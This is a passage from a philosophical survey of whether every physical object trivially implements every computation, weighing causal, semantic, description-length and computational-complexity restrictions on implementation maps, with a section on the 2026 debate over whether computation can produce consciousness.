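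Rescorla thinks that only some computations involve representation, and that the elevator's does not. Shagrir and Sprevak hold the stronger view that all computations do. Shagrir's three-range circuit helps explain the appeal of this view. If a circuit's physical structure fits two computations equally well, what its voltages represent might decide between them.

Whether this excludes Putnam's *a* depends on what it takes to represent something. If a state represents only what it reliably responds to, *a* is a poor candidate, because a cloud passing over the sun would have taken the rock out of that state. But if anyone can give a state a meaning by declaring it, *a* can stand for the number 1 as easily as a voltage can, and the restriction excludes nothing. Rescorla's account doesn't help with the A-and-B automaton, whose states are defined only by their place in the pattern. For such automata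 he relies on restrictions others have proposed, such as strong conditionals, separate components and natural states.

Critics charge that semantic accounts presuppose what they should explain. Many people hoped that computation would explain how a brain state can be about anything, but that explanation is circular if a state has to be about something before it can take part in a computation. A defender can reply that meaning has another source, perhaps the causal links between brain states and the things that produce them, and that computation explains only what the brain does with states that already have meaning. This reply avoids the circularity but gives up on explaining meaning by computation.

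Unlike most of the other authors, Rescorla doesn't try to define implementation without circularity. He compares implementing a computation to following a recipe. The words "add salt" are an instruction only because people use them in a certain way, but given that use, whether a cook added salt is an objective matter.

### Accepting every map

Curtis-Trudel makes a similar appeal to practice but excludes no maps. The argument starts from Gottlob Frege's remark that a pile of playing cards has no number by itself. We get fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, and we can get nearly any number by choosing other units, such as half-cards or thirds of cards. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because someone who asks how many cards there are has already settled what to count.

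On this view implementation is a relation between three things, namely a physical system, a computational model and a labelling scheme. A labelling scheme combines two functions:

- a grouping function, which sorts the system's microscopic states into types;
- an assignment function, which gives each type a mathematical value.

For an ordinary gate, the grouping function puts all voltages from 0.2 to 0.7 volts into one type, and the assignment function gives that type the value 0. Putnam's recipe uses a different scheme for each automaton, so it does not show that a rock implements every automaton under the same scheme.

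People also have good reasons for choosing particular schemes. Engineers design circuits to settle into two voltage ranges, so they group voltages by those ranges. Neuroscientists might group brain states by how often neurons fire. A rock has no neurons, so under their scheme it does not run the brain's program for judging depth. Once we fix a scheme, a robot runs one particular route-finding program, and our predictions about which way it will turn can be wrong.

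Curtis-Trudel allows that we can predict the rock's next state under Putnam's labelling, though we learn little from doing so. But the prediction depends on a map that is defined only up to 12:07. He agrees that a scheme that keeps working in new situations is better, and most of the restrictions other philosophers propose seem designed to pick out such schemes. Curtis-Trudel treats causal and semantic restrictions as advice for different purposes and offers no general account of which schemes are good. He also accepts that scientists who use different schemes may sometimes talk past each other.

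Anderson and Piccinini rejected the comparison with counting, arguing that the pile can in fact be divided into fifty-two parts, whereas Putnam's groups capture nothing about the rock's structure or dynamics.

Schweizer, who denied that running the right program is enough for a mind, also keeps the simple mapping account unchanged and takes the restrictions on maps from psychology and neuroscience. Suppose psychologists propose that the brain manipulates sentence-like symbols in a language of thought. Their map is useful only if it connects the program's inputs and outputs to sentences that people actually hear and speak, and its internal states to brain states that neuroscience recognises. When the program moves to a new state, the brain should move to the matching neural state, and experimenters can check whether it does. If two rival programs could both explain a person's behaviour, these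 neural predictions can favour one of them.

Schweizer compares this attitude with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs when doing so helps us predict it. Treating a laptop as a computer is very useful, unlike treating a stone as one, but Schweizer thinks there is no deeper fact about which of them really computes. Millhouse proposes preferring simple maps, and Schweizer regards simplicity as a good measure of this usefulness.

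The mechanists and Schweizer would often accept the same map of a brain, but they disagree about whether a good map shows what the brain really computes or is only a useful way to describe it. This disagreement may not matter much for psychology, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that running a certain program makes a system conscious, because whether a person is in pain does not depend on what a scientist is trying to explain.

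### Lerchner's mapmaker

A new dispute over this question began in March 2026. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argued that computation always depends on a "mapmaker" and so cannot produce consciousness. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that Lerchner was not speaking for his employer.

1. Physical processes such as voltages vary continuously.
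2. Symbolic computation needs a finite set of distinct, meaningful states.
3. Something has to divide the continuous process into those states.
4. Only an active agent that already has experiences can do this.
5. So computation presupposes experience and cannot be what produces it.

Ma and Kanai describe Lerchner's example of a single changing voltage that we can read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock-market prices. Searle had already said that observers assign 0s and 1s to physical states. Lerchner adds a claim about what the observer must be like, and uses it to argue that experience comes before computation in the order of explanation. *The Abstraction Fallacy* does not restrict consciousness to living things, but it holds that if an artificial system were conscious, this would be because of its physical constitution, not its program.

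Lerchner also argues that giving a program a robot body does not help. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) set out the reasoning in *From Maps to Metabolism*. Sensors turn light or pressure into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into digits, the program works on the digits, and motors turn the results back into movement. The program itself handles only digits. Bishop and Nasuto point out that Searle gave much the same answer to the suggestion of a robot body in 1980.

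The fourth step looks weakest. A designer chose the voltage ranges of a logic gate, but the gate now responds in the same way to 0.3 and 0.5 volts, whether or not anyone is experiencing anything. Ma and Kanai make this point about a transistor. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, but that convention doesn't determine whether the voltage opens the next transistor.

### Intrinsic computational functionalism

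Ma and Kanai argue that if consciousness is computational, it depends on an organisation that a system has regardless of how anyone describes it. They say this organisation must stay the same when we rename the system's variables, and that the variables must constrain one another in ways we can detect by intervening on them. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, responds reliably to intervention but fails the second condition, because in a simple description it has only one variable.

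Their reply to Lerchner separates three choices that people make in describing a system:

- Labels, such as "1" or "Beethoven", are entirely up to the observer.
- The boundary of the system, its variables and the interventions to consider are up to the scientist, but the scientist can choose badly.
- The grain, or how finely to distinguish states, follows from the system's own dynamics once the scientist has made the other choices.

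The main dispute is whether choosing variables is just another way of choosing labels, as Lerchner thinks. Ma and Kanai disagree because an experiment can fail to produce the effects predicted from a choice of variables, whereas no experiment can show that a label is wrong.

Their requirements exclude Putnam's rock for much the same reason that Chalmers's strong conditionals do. Their proposal about grain goes further. One measure they discuss is effective information, which is roughly how much we learn about a system's next state by setting its present one. We could calculate this for fine and coarse groupings of states and choose the grouping with the highest value, without asking what the states mean. But Ma and Kanai accept that different measures can lead to different grains for the same system. Somebody still has to choose the measure, and it is not obvious that an experiment could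 settle that choice.

The companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, gives a mathematical way of grouping states without choosing labels. Let δ\*(*x*, *w*) be the state that a machine reaches from state *x* after a series of inputs *w*, and let *o* give the output in each state. Two states *x* and *y* belong together if

> *o*(δ\*(*x*, *w*)) = *o*(δ\*(*y*, *w*)) for every series of inputs *w*.

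For the counting lamp, this groups 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, which leaves the two states of an ordinary lamp. Nobody can adjust this grouping to suit a theory, but it ignores how a device works inside, so a lookup table would count as the same machine as a brain with the same behaviour.

The paper therefore adds interventions on a system's internal parts and measurements of their effects. It also requires each group of states to correspond to a real difference within the system that affects what it does. The lamp's paper strip fails this test because nothing in the lamp groups PP and PNP together. Chalmers had doubted that we could exclude such a memory without also excluding the divisions of a prime-tester that always outputs zero. Looking at effects inside the device may let us exclude only the memory. The prime-tester stops searching once it finds a divisor, whereas the marks already on the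 strip don't affect what the printer adds next.

### Bishop and Nasuto's reply to the mechanists

Bishop and Nasuto, writing in November 2026, side with Lerchner but say that most of the argument is old. They trace it to Alfred Korzybski's 1933 remark that a map is not the territory it represents. Their own contribution is to use it against the mechanistic account. They concede that mechanists restrict computational descriptions a good deal. David Kaplan and Carl Craver, for example, require a model of the brain to correspond to the parts and activities of a real neural mechanism. But Bishop and Nasuto think such requirements only improve the map.

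Bishop and Nasuto argue that if two different devices carry out the same computation, the computation cannot be identical with either device and must be a type to which both belong. In their view, stricter requirements leave fewer devices in the type, but the type is still abstract, so somebody has to decide which devices belong to it. It does not seem to follow that somebody has to decide. Being spherical is also an abstract type with many different members, and an orange is roughly spherical whether or not anybody has classified it. To show that computation depends on an observer, Bishop and Nasuto need their further claim that the physical facts do not settle a system's states and boundaries. Ma and Kanai agree that scientists have to choose these, but deny that all choices are equally good.

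Bishop and Nasuto hold that consciousness requires a living body's metabolism, or something similar, which gives a system a stake in its own survival. They cite a robot controlled by rat neurons growing on an array of electrodes. The neurons were alive and exchanged signals with the robot, but Bishop and Nasuto see no evidence that the robot understood anything or acted on its own behalf. Their argument concerns what consciousness needs in addition to computation, so someone could accept all of it and still maintain that a laptop runs WordStar and a wall does not.

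## Limiting the length of the map's description

The rules a calculator's user has to learn would fit on a card, but Putnam's map for the rock needs another entry every minute. This suggests a restriction that does not mention causes, functions or meanings. We could measure the length of each map's description, and either reject maps with long descriptions or rank them below maps with short ones.

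### Description length

The description length of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, writes the definition as

> *K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* },

where *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a short description, because a program can print "01" half a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The conditional version, *K*(*x* | *y*), is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when it has *y* to work from. If *y* is a copy of the coin-toss record, that program only has to copy it out.

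For an implementation map, the relevant program takes any physical state of the object and gives the matching state of the automaton.

### How many maps are short

Suppose an object has 1,000 physical states and an automaton has 8. Naming one of eight states takes three bits, so a table that lists the automaton state for each physical state takes 3,000 bits. There are 2³⁰⁰⁰ such tables. There is one program of length zero, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, which makes 2¹⁰¹ − 1 programs of 100 bits or fewer. Each program produces at most one table, so fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of the tables, or less than one in 10⁸⁷², have descriptions of 100 bits or fewer.

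A limit of 100 bits would therefore remove almost all of the possible maps, but Putnam's tables are not typical. An eight-state automaton without inputs has 8⁸ possible rules and 8 possible starting states, or 2²⁷ combinations. If we number the object's 1,000 states in the order it enters them, each combination determines exactly one table. So 27 bits are enough to specify any table Putnam needs, given a general program for running automata.

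The numbering is the difficult part for an ordinary rock. A map has to distinguish *s*₁ from *s*₂ using the rock's physical condition, and it is hard to see how a program could do this without a huge amount of data about the rock and its surroundings. A limit on length therefore seems to exclude Putnam's original example. It is much less effective at excluding a rock that warms steadily in the sun, because the rock's temperature already gives the number of the minute.

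Showing that a map is short is also much easier than showing that it is long, because we only have to write a short program that produces it. No algorithm calculates *K* in general, and Choi cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that no formal system can prove that a description length exceeds a certain bound. So we may be able to show that a laptop has a short map for a program, but not that a particular rock has none.

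### Millhouse's criterion

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, turns the preference for short maps into a formal criterion. An interpretation of a physical system consists of two functions:

- one from states of the physical system to states of an abstract machine;
- one from inputs to the machine to interventions in the physical system.

For the push-button lamp, the first function maps physical conditions of the lamp to OFF or ON, and the second maps the input "press" to the act of pushing the button. The interpretation must also give each counterfactual that is true of the machine an appropriate counterpart that is true of the physical system. This requirement is close to Chalmers's demand for strong conditionals. Millhouse compares rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity and prefers the simpler ones.

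It makes sense to measure the length of both functions. Otherwise somebody could do a calculation in advance and then disturb the system in a way that revealed the answer. The first function might then be very short, but the second would have to include the calculation.

Ranking maps by length alone would give an odd result, though, because the shortest map sends every physical state to the single state of a one-state automaton. In a follow-up, *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse explains that the criterion allows for the machine's complexity by measuring the interpretation's length relative to *K*(*M*), the description length of the machine *M*. Millhouse admits to having been "somewhat vague" about what exactly *K*(*M*) is.

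The follow-up also answers an objection based on a 2006 paper by Joslin. Features such as virtual memory complicate the map from an ordinary computer's hardware to a machine that exists only in software, so a preference for simple maps might count against real computers. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. This seems right for virtual memory, because the map can be kept short by using the computer's own pointers.

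Joslin also describes a harmless "worm" that moves from computer to computer, working out a few more digits of pi at each stop and taking the digits with it. Millhouse thinks that, under the criterion, the computation does take place at each stop, since only the travelling is unusual.

### Short maps for a clock and a strip

Chalmers's clock and dial are a harder case for the criterion. The following calculation is not Millhouse's. Let the dial have one position for each state of an automaton without inputs. The map can then be a program with three steps:

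1. Read the clock's state *t* and the dial's position *j*.
2. Start the automaton in its *j*th state.
3. Apply the automaton's rule *t* − 1 times and give the result.

Suppose it takes *r* bits to say how to read the clock and dial, and *c* bits to say "apply this rule this many times". The map's description length is then at most

> *r* + *K*(*M*) + *c*.

The number of steps in the run does not appear in this formula, so the map's description is equally short whether the run lasts seven minutes or a billion years.

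The same method works for an automaton with inputs if the object has an input memory. The program reads the strip of paper instead of the clock and applies the rule to each recorded input in turn. Its length has the same form, but *r* is now the number of bits needed to read the strip and dial. A table giving the counting lamp's state for each of the about two million possible records on a 20-step strip would take about 4.2 million bits. A program can avoid this table by counting the Ps, adding the dial's position, and taking the remainder after division by 4.

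The counterfactual condition does not exclude these maps, since Chalmers showed that both meet the strong conditionals. The function from inputs to interventions does not exclude them either, because "press" still means pushing the button. Millhouse calls Chalmers's device an "input recorder" and notes that its memory is finite, although some automata accept inputs of any length. But if that disqualified the recorder, it would be unclear how any physical system could implement a Turing machine, whose tape is infinite.

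A legitimate map of a real computer specifies where the memory cells are and which voltages count as 1. It doesn't have to include the program's rule, because the hardware applies the rule. If the rule is long, this makes the map shorter than one that has to include the rule. That isn't necessarily true if the rule is short.

The table below uses invented but plausible numbers: 1,000 bits to read the strip and dial, another 200 to run a rule, and 10,000 to describe the computer's memory. The strip's device must have the same outputs as the machine, so the examples are the prime-tester that always outputs zero and a word processor with its screen and printer unplugged.

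| Object | Read as | *K*(*M*) in bits | Length of map in bits | Length ÷ *K*(*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip | record of key presses | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Strip | prime-tester | 2,000 | 3,200 | 1.6 |
| Strip | word processor | 800,000 | 801,200 | 1.00 |
| Real computer | prime-tester | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Real computer | word processor | 800,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

On these numbers, the strip has a shorter map as a prime-tester than the real computer does, even though nothing in the strip divides any numbers. Dividing by *K*(*M*) doesn't change this, since the machine is the same in both cases. Strangely, it would also make the strip rate better as a word processor than as a record of key presses. Subtracting *K*(*M*) instead would favor the record, leaving it with 900 bits against the word processor's 1,200. So the vagueness that Millhouse admits to can affect which interpretation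 is favored.

### Where the rule has to come from

The real computer does far better than the strip as a word processor, and there is a general reason for this. Suppose an interpretation *I* meets the strong conditionals, and a program *P* predicts how the object will respond to any intervention. To find out where *M* goes from state *q* on input *i*, we can search for a physical state that the interpretation sends to *q*. We then use *P* to predict the result of the intervention for *i*, and translate that result back into a state of *M*. By repeating this, we can recover the machine's whole rule, so

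> *K*(*M*) ≤ *K*(*I*) + *K*(*P*) + *c*′,

where *c*′ is the small number of bits needed to describe the search. This means that the information in the rule has to come from the interpretation or from the way the object behaves. It takes few bits to describe how a strip of paper behaves, so a map that reads it as a word processor must be nearly as long as the word processor. In a real computer, the stored program is part of what determines the machine's behaviour, and the map can be short.

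Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, reaches a similar conclusion less formally, arguing that any map from a list of consecutive integers to a machine must be as complex as the machine itself. The list can take the rock's place, as Bishop's counter did. The inequality supports Manheim's claim for integers and clocks, but gives weaker support for rocks in general, because a rock's exact physical behaviour may take a vast number of bits to describe.

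We might therefore require a map's description to be much shorter than the machine's, say less than half of *K*(*M*). This would exclude every reading of the strip in the table and keep the real computer's word processor, but it would also exclude the real computer's prime-tester and most simple devices. Choi estimates that a logic gate has about 4 bits of structure, and specifying which voltages count as 1 surely takes more than 2 bits.

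The requirement might still be enough for arguments about minds. Choi estimates that a brain's synapses hold roughly 10¹⁴ bits of information. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one of a hundred billion neurons, so a map matching every neuron to a component of an automaton would take about 3.7 × 10¹² bits. If the brain's program needs something like 10¹⁴ bits, this map is less than a twentieth as long as the program. A map from a strip of paper to the same program would be about as long as the program.

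A commenter on Manheim's post suggests comparing histories instead of rules. Let *x* be a record of a person's nervous system states and *y* a record of sand swirling in a storm. If *K*(*x* | *y*) ÷ *K*(*x*) is close to 0, the sand might in some sense be emulating the nervous system, but the commenter expects the ratio to be closer to 1. This test correctly excludes clocks, because the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on gives almost no help in producing *x*.

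This limit does not rule out the input memory. Suppose somebody tosses a coin at each of a million steps to decide whether to press the counting lamp's button. The lamp's history shows every decision, so describing it takes about a million bits. Someone who has the strip needs only the rule for turning presses into numbers to work out that history. Even if the rule takes 1,000 bits, the ratio is about 0.001, so the strip passes as an emulation of the lamp.

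### The choice of language

A description length also depends on the language of the program. Somebody could design a language in which a single symbol stands for Putnam's whole table, and the table would then have a very short description. The usual reply is that for any two universal languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c*ᵤᵥ such that

> |*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*ᵤᵥ for every *x*.

The lengths of a string's shortest descriptions in two languages can differ only by a limited amount, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* points out that this limit depends only on the length of the translator, not on the string. Millhouse gives the same answer to worries about the choice of language.

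No language has more than 2¹⁰¹ − 1 programs of 100 bits or less, so the limit on the number of short tables holds in every language, although which tables are short depends on the language. But the constant can matter when we compare two particular maps. In the example above, the map that makes the strip a prime-tester was 6,800 bits shorter than the real computer's map. A translator can easily be longer than that, so a different language might reverse the order. We could insist on a language that is natural for physics, but then we would again have to say what is natural.

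*On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* defines a different measure, based on how hard it is for one physical computer to predict another. If our universe allows a physical computer that is universal for all the others, this measure is unique and requires no arbitrary choice of language. But it is about prediction, so someone would still have to show how it applies to implementation maps.

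Bennett's *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that simplicity is a property of form and that its connection with function depends on interpretation. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to use simplicity to find the right interpretation in the first place.

A defender of a limit on length must also choose how to describe the physical states. Pruss (2018) imagines a world just like ours down to the level of atoms, but where electrons are not fundamental and reduce in a complicated way to much more basic things. A map from the most basic level to neurons might be far longer in that world than in ours. If people there did not compute for that reason, we would be remarkably lucky that our own physics is simple enough for thought. The defender could start the map from atoms, which are the same in both worlds, but would then need a reason other than the map's length for starting there.

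### A cutoff or a matter of degree

Millhouse treats implementation as a matter of degree, and considers versions with a threshold but does not endorse them. According to the Santa Fe Institute, a later paper by Millhouse applies the same idea to patterns in general, so that a pattern is less real if finding it takes a more complex interpretation.

Treating this as a matter of degree seems fine for most scientific purposes. Curtis-Trudel compares choosing a labelling scheme to fitting a curve. We can always add terms to a formula until it passes through every data point, but this makes the formula less simple and may make its predictions worse. Putnam's map is like a formula with a separate term for every point.

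Degrees of implementation are harder to accept if implementing a program is enough for having a mind, because a rock would then have every mind to some very slight degree. With a cutoff instead, at say a million bits, one extra bit in the shortest map would make the difference between having a mind and having none. The exact cutoff would also depend on the programming language used to describe the map, and it would be very strange if that choice determined whether something was in pain. Millhouse denies that simulating a machine is enough to implement it, so anyone uploading a mind to a computer might have to check that the simulation met further conditions.

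In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) rejects economy of description as a way to separate real patterns in data from spurious ones, and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. One example is the height of the sea, where oceanographers treat patterns of increasing complexity as real. The simplest is an ellipsoid, which comes from the Earth's rotation and leaves large errors. A more complex one reflects variations in gravity, which make the sea about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Still more complex patterns come from tides, currents and wind.

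The example is good evidence against a sharp cutoff, because the more complex patterns have physical causes just as the ellipsoid does. But it doesn't show that length is irrelevant. McAllister says the patterns scientists pick out are usually much simpler than the data, and a table that only lists the data is not much simpler than the data.

### Choi's reply to Putnam

In April 2026, Choi used conditional description length to answer Putnam directly. The answer is part of a definition of intelligence, on which the intelligence density of a system *S* is

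> log *N*(*S*) ÷ *C*(*S*).

*C*(*S*) is the description length of the whole system, and *N*(*S*) is the number of independent outputs it can give in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to describe the other, so that *K*(*o* | *o*′) ≈ *K*(*o*) and *K*(*o*′ | *o*) ≈ *K*(*o*′).

A lookup table needs more bits for every new answer, so its density falls towards zero as it grows. Choi calculates a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation. The ordinary method of multiplication takes only about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length, so its density grows without limit. Choi classes the table as memorisation and the multiplication method as knowledge.

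If a rock implemented every automaton, its density would be infinite. Choi replies that relabelling a rock's states afterwards does not create independent outputs. If one state determines the next, the second is much easier to describe given the first. A wall also gives no independent outputs for different inputs, so its density is about zero.

The argument about successive states would count against real computers too. Choi proves that if a computer applies a rule *F* at each step, then

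> *K*(*o*ᵢ₊₁ | *o*ᵢ) ≤ |*F*| + a constant.

Each output of a genuine computation is easy to describe given the previous one. A computer differs from a wall because it gives independent outputs for different inputs. But Putnam's theorem was about internal states, without inputs or outputs. So a wall can have no intelligence by this definition and still pass through the states of any automaton under some map.

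The input memory is a problem here too. Suppose we count the printed strip as the device's output. After *n* random presses or non-presses, there are 2ⁿ possible strips, and most pairs of them are independent. The description of the printer stays the same length, because Choi does not count working memory such as paper. The printer's density grows without limit, so it meets the definition of knowing its domain. Choi concedes that a source of true randomness also meets the definition, and relies on correctness to tell whether a system's outputs are directed at a task.

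Requiring correct answers does not rule out the strip if we read it through a short map. Suppose the strip records two numbers and the map multiplies them. The answer is right for every pair of numbers, and the map adds only about 800 bits to the description. By Choi's definition, the printer and the map together know how to multiply, but the map does all of the multiplying.

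## Limiting the computing power of the map

A short program can take a very long time to run, so a limit on description length still admits short maps that read a clock or a strip of paper and then apply an automaton's rule as often as necessary. Computational complexity theory studies the resources a computation needs, mainly time and memory, and a limit on those resources might exclude such maps.

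### Aaronson's waterfall

In 2011 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, proposed a limit of this kind. He was answering a triviality argument about a natural waterfall such as Niagara Falls:

1. The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a final state. If the laws are reversible, no two initial states lead to the same final state.
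2. Choose *n* initial states *s*₁, …, *sₙ*, and let *t*₁, …, *tₙ* be the final states they lead to.
3. Take any permutation σ of the numbers 1 to *n*, which is a rule that sends each of these numbers to one of them and never sends two to the same one.
4. Label each *sᵢ* with *i* and each *tᵢ* with σ(*i*).

Under these labels the waterfall takes *i* to σ(*i*), so it computes σ. For example, σ could multiply a number from 1 to 6 by 3 and take the remainder after division by 7. This sends 5 to 1, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. We label *s*₅ with 5 and *t*₅ with 1, so when the waterfall goes from *s*₅ to *t*₅, the label on its final state is the correct answer. Unlike Putnam's map for the rock, these labels cover all *n* starting states, not just the one that occurred. The permutation could also be a chess program, if its output includes the position as well as the move, so that no two positions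 give the same output.

Some people conclude that mere computation cannot give rise to meaning. Chalmers parodied this inference by arguing that a cake recipe, being mere syntax, can never produce anything crumbly. Aaronson asks in reply how somebody would actually get chess moves from a waterfall. They would need a reduction, a procedure that solves one problem by translating it into another and translating the answer back. The reduction would have to turn a chess position into an initial state of the water, let the water fall, and read a good move off the final state. There are far too many chess positions to list the labels in a table, so an algorithm has to compute them. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such algorithm would just solve the chess problem itself. In the small example, too, we found the label for *t*₅ by multiplying 5 by 3.

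He turns this into a conjecture about oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that an algorithm can consult and that answers at once.

> For any chess-playing algorithm that consults a waterfall oracle, there is an equally good algorithm, with similar time and memory requirements, that does not consult it.

If the conjecture is true, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, regardless of anyone's point of view. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would probably require detailed knowledge of how waterfalls behave.

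### The lesson from P-completeness

Complexity theorists have met the same difficulty. They count an algorithm as efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in the size *n* of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of problems that have efficient algorithms. NP is the class of problems whose solutions we can check efficiently, as with a Sudoku, even if they are hard to find. A problem in NP is NP-complete if an efficient algorithm with an oracle for it could solve every other problem in NP.

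The same definition cannot pick out the hardest problems in P. It would count a problem in P as P-complete if an efficient algorithm with an oracle for that problem could solve every other problem in P. Every problem in P, including deciding whether a number is even, meets this condition, because the algorithm can ignore the oracle and solve the other problem unaided.

The remedy is to weaken the algorithm that consults the oracle. A popular choice is to allow it only logarithmic space. It may reread the input any number of times, but its working memory is limited to a fixed multiple of log *n* bits. For an input of a million symbols, log *n* is about 20. This is enough memory to keep track of a few places in the input, but far too little to copy it.

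Evaluating a circuit is a standard P-complete problem. The input is a list of AND, OR and NOT gates, each of which takes its inputs from earlier in the list, and the task is to find the output of the last gate. The obvious method is to go through the list in order and store each gate's output. This takes one bit of memory per gate, which is far more than logarithmic space allows. An algorithm could recompute outputs instead of storing them, but nobody has found a way to do this in logarithmic space for every circuit.

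Aaronson applies the same remedy to the waterfall. He argues that the claim that a chess computation is equivalent to a simulation of a waterfall has content only if we can translate between the two with a model of computation too weak to solve either problem by itself.

### Whether logarithmic space is really weaker

This version of the rule relies on logarithmic space being weaker than polynomial time. L is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in logarithmic space. Every problem in L is also in P, because *c* log *n* bits of memory have only about *nᶜ* possible contents, and an algorithm that returned to the same situation would loop forever. Most complexity theorists believe that P also contains problems outside L. No one had proved this in 2011, and apparently no one has as of early December 2026.

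AI systems settled many questions in theoretical computer science during the autumn of 2026, but none of the results in that field listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) separates L from P. The collection does include a proof that L = BPL, which means that tossing coins does not let an algorithm do more in logarithmic space. Letting an implementation map toss coins would therefore not get round the limit.

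In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains in its closing paragraph that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. On 3 December, the blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still described P versus NP as open.

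The Tree Evaluation Problem has become a less promising candidate for a problem in P but not in L. Each leaf of a tree holds a value, each branching point has a table for combining the values below it, and the task is to find the value at the root. James Cook and Ian Mertz showed in 2024 that memory of order log *n* × log log *n* is enough, which is only slightly more than logarithmic, but their algorithm does not run in polynomial time. Asadi and Cleve (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that uses memory of order (log *n*)¹⁺ᵋ for any ε above zero. Even an algorithm that used only logarithmic memory would not show that L = P, because nobody has shown that Tree Evaluation is P-complete.

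### Maps that run the automaton

Suppose a strip of paper records the description of a circuit, followed by a blank for each step a computer would take to evaluate it. A real computer given the same circuit stores the output of each gate in a memory cell. The implementation map can find the computer's answer by reading the right cell. This takes only logarithmic space, because the map has to store little more than the cell's address.

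The strip contains the question but not the answer, so a map that reads the strip as the same computer has to evaluate the circuit. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so if the map could do this in logarithmic space, every problem in P would be in L. The limit therefore excludes this map unless L = P, even though the map is only a short program and satisfies Chalmers's strong conditionals. The same reasoning excludes a clock and dial if the dial's position specifies the circuit and the map has to run the computer's rule once for each tick.

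The limit excludes only maps that need too much memory, so it still allows some that run an automaton. One of these is the map that reads Chalmers's zero-outputter as a prime-tester. After *k* blank inputs, this map has to do long division by at most the numbers from 2 to *k* + 1, in turn. For this it only needs to store the current remainder, which takes about log *k* bits, and its place in the record. The record has at least *k* symbols, so this fits within the limit. The limit allows this map because trial division is slow but uses little memory, and the strip grows by a blank at every step.

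| Object | Read as | What the map has to do | Within logarithmic space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | circuit evaluator | find one memory cell | yes |
| Strip | counting lamp | count the presses, starting again at every fourth | yes |
| Strip | prime-tester | divide by one number after another | yes |
| Strip | circuit evaluator | evaluate every gate | no, unless L = P |

Running a machine with *m* bits of memory for *T* steps takes about *m* + log *T* bits by the direct method, while the map may use only a multiple of log *T* bits. The limit therefore matters for machines with a lot of memory relative to how long they run, and a brain would be one. A strip that recorded one input every millisecond for eighty years would have about 2.5 trillion symbols, whose logarithm is about 41. Running an automaton with a hundred billion on-off switches by the direct method would take about a hundred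 billion bits, far more than the map would have even if we allowed it a million times 41 bits.

### Simple automata and finite objects

The counting lamp passes easily, because the map needs only two bits to keep a count from 0 to 3. Any given finite-state automaton has a fixed number of states, so the map can run it with a fixed amount of memory, and a logarithmic memory limit exceeds that amount once the strip is long enough. This is a serious weakness in the limit, since the dispute began with finite-state automata.

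We could allow the map even less power. Aaronson notes that classes smaller than logarithmic space almost always suffice for P-completeness. One such class consists of circuits with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and AND and OR gates that can each take any number of inputs. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that these circuits cannot tell whether the number of 1s in their input is odd, unless the number of gates grows faster than any polynomial. A push-button lamp is lit after an odd number of presses, so under this limit the strip is provably not a push-button lamp. The corresponding quantum circuits can't tell odd from even either, according to one of the OpenAI proofs listed in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

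But some automata are very simple, such as an alarm that stays on once somebody has pressed its button. The alarm is on if there is at least one P on the strip, and a single OR gate can check that. Any class of maps strong enough to look something up in an ordinary computer's memory can probably run a few automata this simple. That may not matter much, since nobody would base a theory of the mind on them.

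The finite size of real objects is a harder problem. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed for a computation grow with the size of its input, so they don't limit the resources used on an input of one particular size. A rock has only finitely many states that we could ever tell apart. An ordinary chessboard has finitely many positions, so a gigantic table of good moves counts as a chess program whose running time never grows. Aaronson accepts a related objection to polynomial time, that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. He answers that polynomial time has matched practical efficiency so often that theorists became comfortable with it.

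That answer works for algorithms because people run them on larger and larger inputs. We can also imagine the same computer with more memory, or the same program on a larger chessboard, but it is unclear what would count as the same waterfall for a larger chessboard. For a single object, we could drop the classes and count bits and steps directly, as with the 41 bits and the hundred billion. We would then need a cutoff for how many are too many, which is the kind of cutoff that caused trouble for description length. The gap for a brain is so large that the exact cutoff hardly matters, but it would matter for small devices.

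### Encoding and decoding

How much computation a map needs also depends on how we write down the physical states. Factoring a number is hard when it is written in decimal or binary, but would take no work if it were written as a list of its prime factors. Similarly, somebody could describe each state of the waterfall by a string that included a good chess move, and the map would only need to copy out the move.

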